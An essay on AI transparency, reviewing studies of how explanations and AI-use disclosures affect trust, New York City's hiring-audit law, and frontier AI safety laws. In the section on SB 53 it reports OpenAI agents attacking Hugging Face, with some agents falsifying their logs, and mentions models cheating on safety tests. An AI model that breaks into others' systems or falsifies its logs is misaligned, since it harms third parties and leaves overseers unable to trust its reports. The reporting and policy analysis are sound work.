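Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument but not for the reasoning itself, which helped people recognise right answers and did not affect how they judged wrong ones. Showing arguments both for and against the answer helped people most in rejecting wrong answers. However, the improvement over showing only the answer was about seven judgements out of roughly 100, so a larger study could easily find something different.

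Participants were also poor judges of which text came from the model's actual reasoning. In 83% of cases, they found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a second model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the original reasoning in only 56.5% of cases.

People may trust a model's reasoning more if they can edit it. *CogInstrument* (2026) turned a model's reasoning about a plan into a diagram that users could inspect and correct. Users' median rating of their trust in how the system presented its reasoning was 5.5, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary interface. That trust might be warranted, since users could fix mistakes, but the ratings don't measure whether they accepted fewer bad plans.

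### Which explanations work, and for whom

Differences in expertise explain some of these results. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly without any explanation, but only 61.5% when shown arguments for and against. People who thought they could solve the problem given time judged 47.4% correctly without an explanation and 64% with the arguments. These groups were small, but it makes sense that the arguments would be of little use to someone who already knows the answer.

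How hard it is to check an answer also varies between tasks. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that chatbot users can look up a fact or ask the question again, whereas people using other decision tools often can't check a recommendation before they have to act. A link may be enough for someone asking about Brazil's population, but a loan officer with ten minutes per application needs the credit bureau's record on the same screen as the recommendation.

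The evidence therefore favours explanations that help people find a particular mistake quickly, such as relevant sources, a warning about an unusual case or an honest statement of doubt. It gives much less support to long, fluent arguments for whatever the system recommends. This fits Onora O'Neill's view that information helps people place their trust well only if they can check it.

The lender could show its officers how confident the tool is and link each of the three inputs to the document it came from. It could also ask them to make their own decision before they see the recommendation. That takes longer, so the lender might do it only for applications close to the bar of 20, where a small mistake can change the result.

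### Telling people that AI was involved

Disclosing AI use tends to lower people's trust in whoever used it. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

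The summary of Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) attributes the fall in trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people think someone has done a job in a proper and accepted way. They found that trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded, and whether it was mandatory or voluntary. The fall was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

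The amount of detail may matter too. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. A detailed disclosure of the AI use lowered readers' trust and their willingness to subscribe, even though it said a human had reviewed the article, while a one-line disclosure lowered neither. Around two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed version.

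This loss of trust may be a failure or a correction, depending on what people believed before. If students assumed their professor had read every essay, they were wrong, and the disclosure corrected them. They could reasonably trust the professor less even if the AI graded perfectly, because they expected a person's attention. But if they also conclude the grades are inaccurate, they may be making a new mistake.

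A rise or fall in average trust doesn't show whether trust has become more accurate. A label that makes readers doubt accurate and inaccurate articles equally makes them more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. Researchers would need to compare the label's effect on each kind of article, as Bansal and colleagues did with right and wrong recommendations.

Prajod and colleagues found one sign that a disclosure can make readers more careful. Participants could use a token to see an article's source, and believed their tokens were limited. They checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure, and most often after the detailed one. Unlike a general loss of trust, checking a source can reveal which articles are wrong. The one-line disclosure seems better for publishers because it led to more checking without reducing trust or subscriptions, but 40 readers are too few to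 be sure.

Even when the loss of trust is justified, it penalizes people who are honest about using AI. Those who say nothing avoid it unless someone finds out, in which case they lose even more trust, according to an article by the two researchers on a University of Arizona website. A designer who doubts anyone will find out therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Requiring everyone to disclose wouldn't remove the penalty, but if the rule were enforced, honest designers would no longer lose clients to those who hide their use of AI.

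## Do legal duties turn disclosure into accountability?

Disclosure rules can be hard to enforce, as New York City has found. In July 2023 it became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and researchers and state auditors have since tested how well the law works.

A useful comparison of disclosure laws covers what a company must disclose, who receives the information, who checks it, and what happens if the company breaks the rules.

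### An audit law with few visible audits

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), an employer must complete a bias audit in the year before it uses such a tool and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must post the results on its website.

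The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

Suppose the lender uses software to screen applicants for loan officer jobs, and the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women. The ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the lender would only have to publish the ratio.

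*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for these audits about four months after the law took effect. The researchers trained 155 Cornell students to look for audits and notices from 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They then checked the students' findings and asked the employers whether the search had missed any audits or notices, which turned up two more audits.

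| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

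### Why a missing audit proves nothing

An employer that has posted no audit may be breaking the law, may not use hiring software at all, or may use software that the law doesn't cover. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

The lender needs an audit if its manager gives the software's score 60% of the weight and the interview 40%, but not if the manager weights them equally. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and an applicant can't tell which one needs an audit.

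Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't tell how many of the others are in breach. Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so the 18 audits from that group don't amount to a compliance rate of 5%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also have a good reason not to publish a bad result. If the lender posts its 0.7, anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination can use that figure as evidence. The city can fine the lender $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for posting nothing. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

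The published results are what one would expect if employers were hiding the bad ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it, and one employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began. This doesn't prove that employers withheld bad results, but anyone who relied on the posted audits could easily conclude that hiring software is fairer than it is.

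More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by early November 2024. Employers still decide whether the law applies to them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also lets auditors decide how they access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

The law was supposed to help job seekers avoid biased tools, but it has given them little they can use. The students often clicked through 17 to 19 pages of a website and found nothing. When they did find an audit, it was usually a set of tables with too little explanation for an applicant to act on.

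### The state audits the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. The audit called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. When state auditors made test complaints through the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible for enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a hotline that worked would miss many cases, because people who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to call.

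The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The city knew about all 32 because researchers or campaigners had found their published audits. An employer that published a flawed audit was therefore more likely to face a review than one that published nothing.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tries it. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

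Enforcement may improve anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect a more aggressive department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. But Levine's investigators would have to find out how much weight each employer gives its software before they could show that a missing audit is illegal.

### Rules for frontier developers

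California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to disclose safety information. Six companies have also made a voluntary agreement with the White House.

| Rules | What companies disclose | To whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents | The public; incidents go to a state emergency office | State officials; no compulsory outside audit | $1 million per violation |
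| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | The public and the state | A state oversight office | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | The public and the state | An independent auditor, every year | $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | A summary of training data, technical documents, serious incidents | The summary is public; most of the rest goes to regulators | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
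| White House accord, from December 2026 | A plan for technical safety controls | The public | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board | None |

SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

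*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for good evidence, people may get hurt first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they do so that government bodies can verify it.

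The law also makes the published framework binding. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its published safety policy mostly risked damage to its reputation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

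A company that can be fined for breaking its promises may make vaguer ones. For example, if the lender had promised to compare refusal rates across age groups every quarter, its lawyers might now advise it to promise only "periodic" comparisons. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the questions California still has to settle.

The law's provisions for verifying companies' claims are also weaker than those that rely on companies' own disclosures. Companies must say how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety if they describe what they removed and why. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

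### Why the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an early test of incident reporting under California's SB 53. The state said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" shows why. It has four parts:

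1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

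Losing control of hundreds of agents satisfies the third part only if someone gets hurt, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The damage was also far below the level the second part requires. The fourth part is harder to rule out because some agents falsified parts of their logs. But lawyers could dispute whether the exercises were designed to provoke deception, and whether breaking into one company's systems shows a higher risk of catastrophe.

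The office of California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is less sure than the state. It says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents were reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). This resembles the problem with Local Law 144, since a developer has to decide whether an incident is reportable when the state may not yet know it happened. In this case, OpenAI itself revealed the attack.

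The threshold also excludes near misses, which are often the most useful incidents to learn from. For example, a lender that had to report scoring errors only after they bankrupted someone would not have to report the problem with closed store cards.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants developers to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This definition would closely fit the Hugging Face attack but might miss other kinds of failure.

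Bauer-Kahan's bill, introduced in December, would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model, and let a state agency shut models down in an emergency. The legislature can take it up in January.

A company can face legal consequences for an incident it had no duty to report. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to it, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). If the suit succeeds, it may do more to hold OpenAI to account than an incident report would have. But the suit followed a public disclosure, and a developer that fears being sued has a reason not to disclose its next incident unless the law requires it to.

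### Faster reports and compulsory audits

New York and Illinois closely followed California's law but tried to strengthen different parts of it. New York added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, according to Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident.

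Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor assesses whether the company substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted report and sends them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

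These audits should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. They are less useful when the framework itself is weak, because the company chooses most of the standards the auditor applies. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose risks but leaves investors to judge them. Investors can sell their shares, but people who live with the risks of a frontier model may not be its customers, so they have nothing comparable to withdraw.

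It is also not yet clear who is qualified to do these audits. California has passed one law that asks a state agency to develop audit standards with outside experts and another that creates a register of AI auditors, and Virginia is studying a licensing scheme, according to Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. Illinois has given companies until 2028 to comply, partly to let a market for auditors develop, so there is no evidence yet on how well compulsory frontier audits work.

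### Disclosure to a regulator in Europe

The EU relies more on confidential disclosure. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also keep technical documents ready for regulators and give businesses that build on their models the information they need.

The Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

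A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model, and to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. They also agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

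The Code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems to make it better suited than SB 53 to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the model behind most of the agents might have been exempt from the European duties too. That model was internal, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

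The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it and impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

On paper, this is the strongest check, because the regulator doesn't depend on an auditor the company chose. But the public sees much less, so outsiders would struggle to check on the AI Office itself.

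### A voluntary accord in Washington

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the White House accord's four commitments in September and added dates in December. Stan reports that by 31 December each company should have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

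The accord doesn't say when the auditors must finish their work, and it sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, never publish a finding, and still keep its promise. The deadlines are still of some use, because anyone can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor, and which one. They also fall a year before the compulsory audits in Illinois.

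Congress could replace these promises with law, but it could also weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is before the current Congress and will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed when the next one begins on 3 January. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced, would create a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

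### The case against mandates

Some critics think the states should not have passed such laws. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* describes state AI policy as a "regulatory briar patch" of fear-based laws that could damage a young industry before people benefit from it. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

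Cost is a fairly weak argument against legal duties for frontier safety. The three state laws are so similar that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls them "a de facto national framework", so a company can reuse most of its work. Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate is that the most limited kind of audit costs up to $600,000. That is 0.12% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for the largest developers. Audits with deeper access would cost more, and so would delays to a release.

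Cost matters more for laws like New York City's, which can apply to an ordinary employer that rents a single software tool. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city to comply. Whether that helped applicants depends on whether the people who replaced the software are less biased, and no law requires an audit of them.

A better objection is that nobody knows enough yet to write good standards. If legislators had fixed a list of required safety tests in 2023, companies might still be running them even though newer models had found ways to cheat on them. SB 53 and the laws modeled on it mostly avoid this by letting companies write their own frameworks, but that leaves auditors with no common standard to apply. Fixing one problem tends to worsen the other, and Illinois's delay until 2028 only gives people more time to work on both.

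Government reviewers may not be independent either. The federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The task force behind the White House accord belongs to the same administration. Officials who want their country's companies to stay ahead may be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass those companies.

Expertise is also so scarce that the same people move between companies, governments and research groups. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. These moves don't make the report biased, and California needs staff who understand the law. But a regulator who might later want a job at a frontier company has some of the same incentives as an auditor who wants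 to be rehired.

New York City's department had no obvious stake in the employers it reviewed, yet it found only one problem where the state found at least 17. The state could discover this discrepancy because it was a separate body with access to the city's records, and because the 32 companies had published audits that others could reread.
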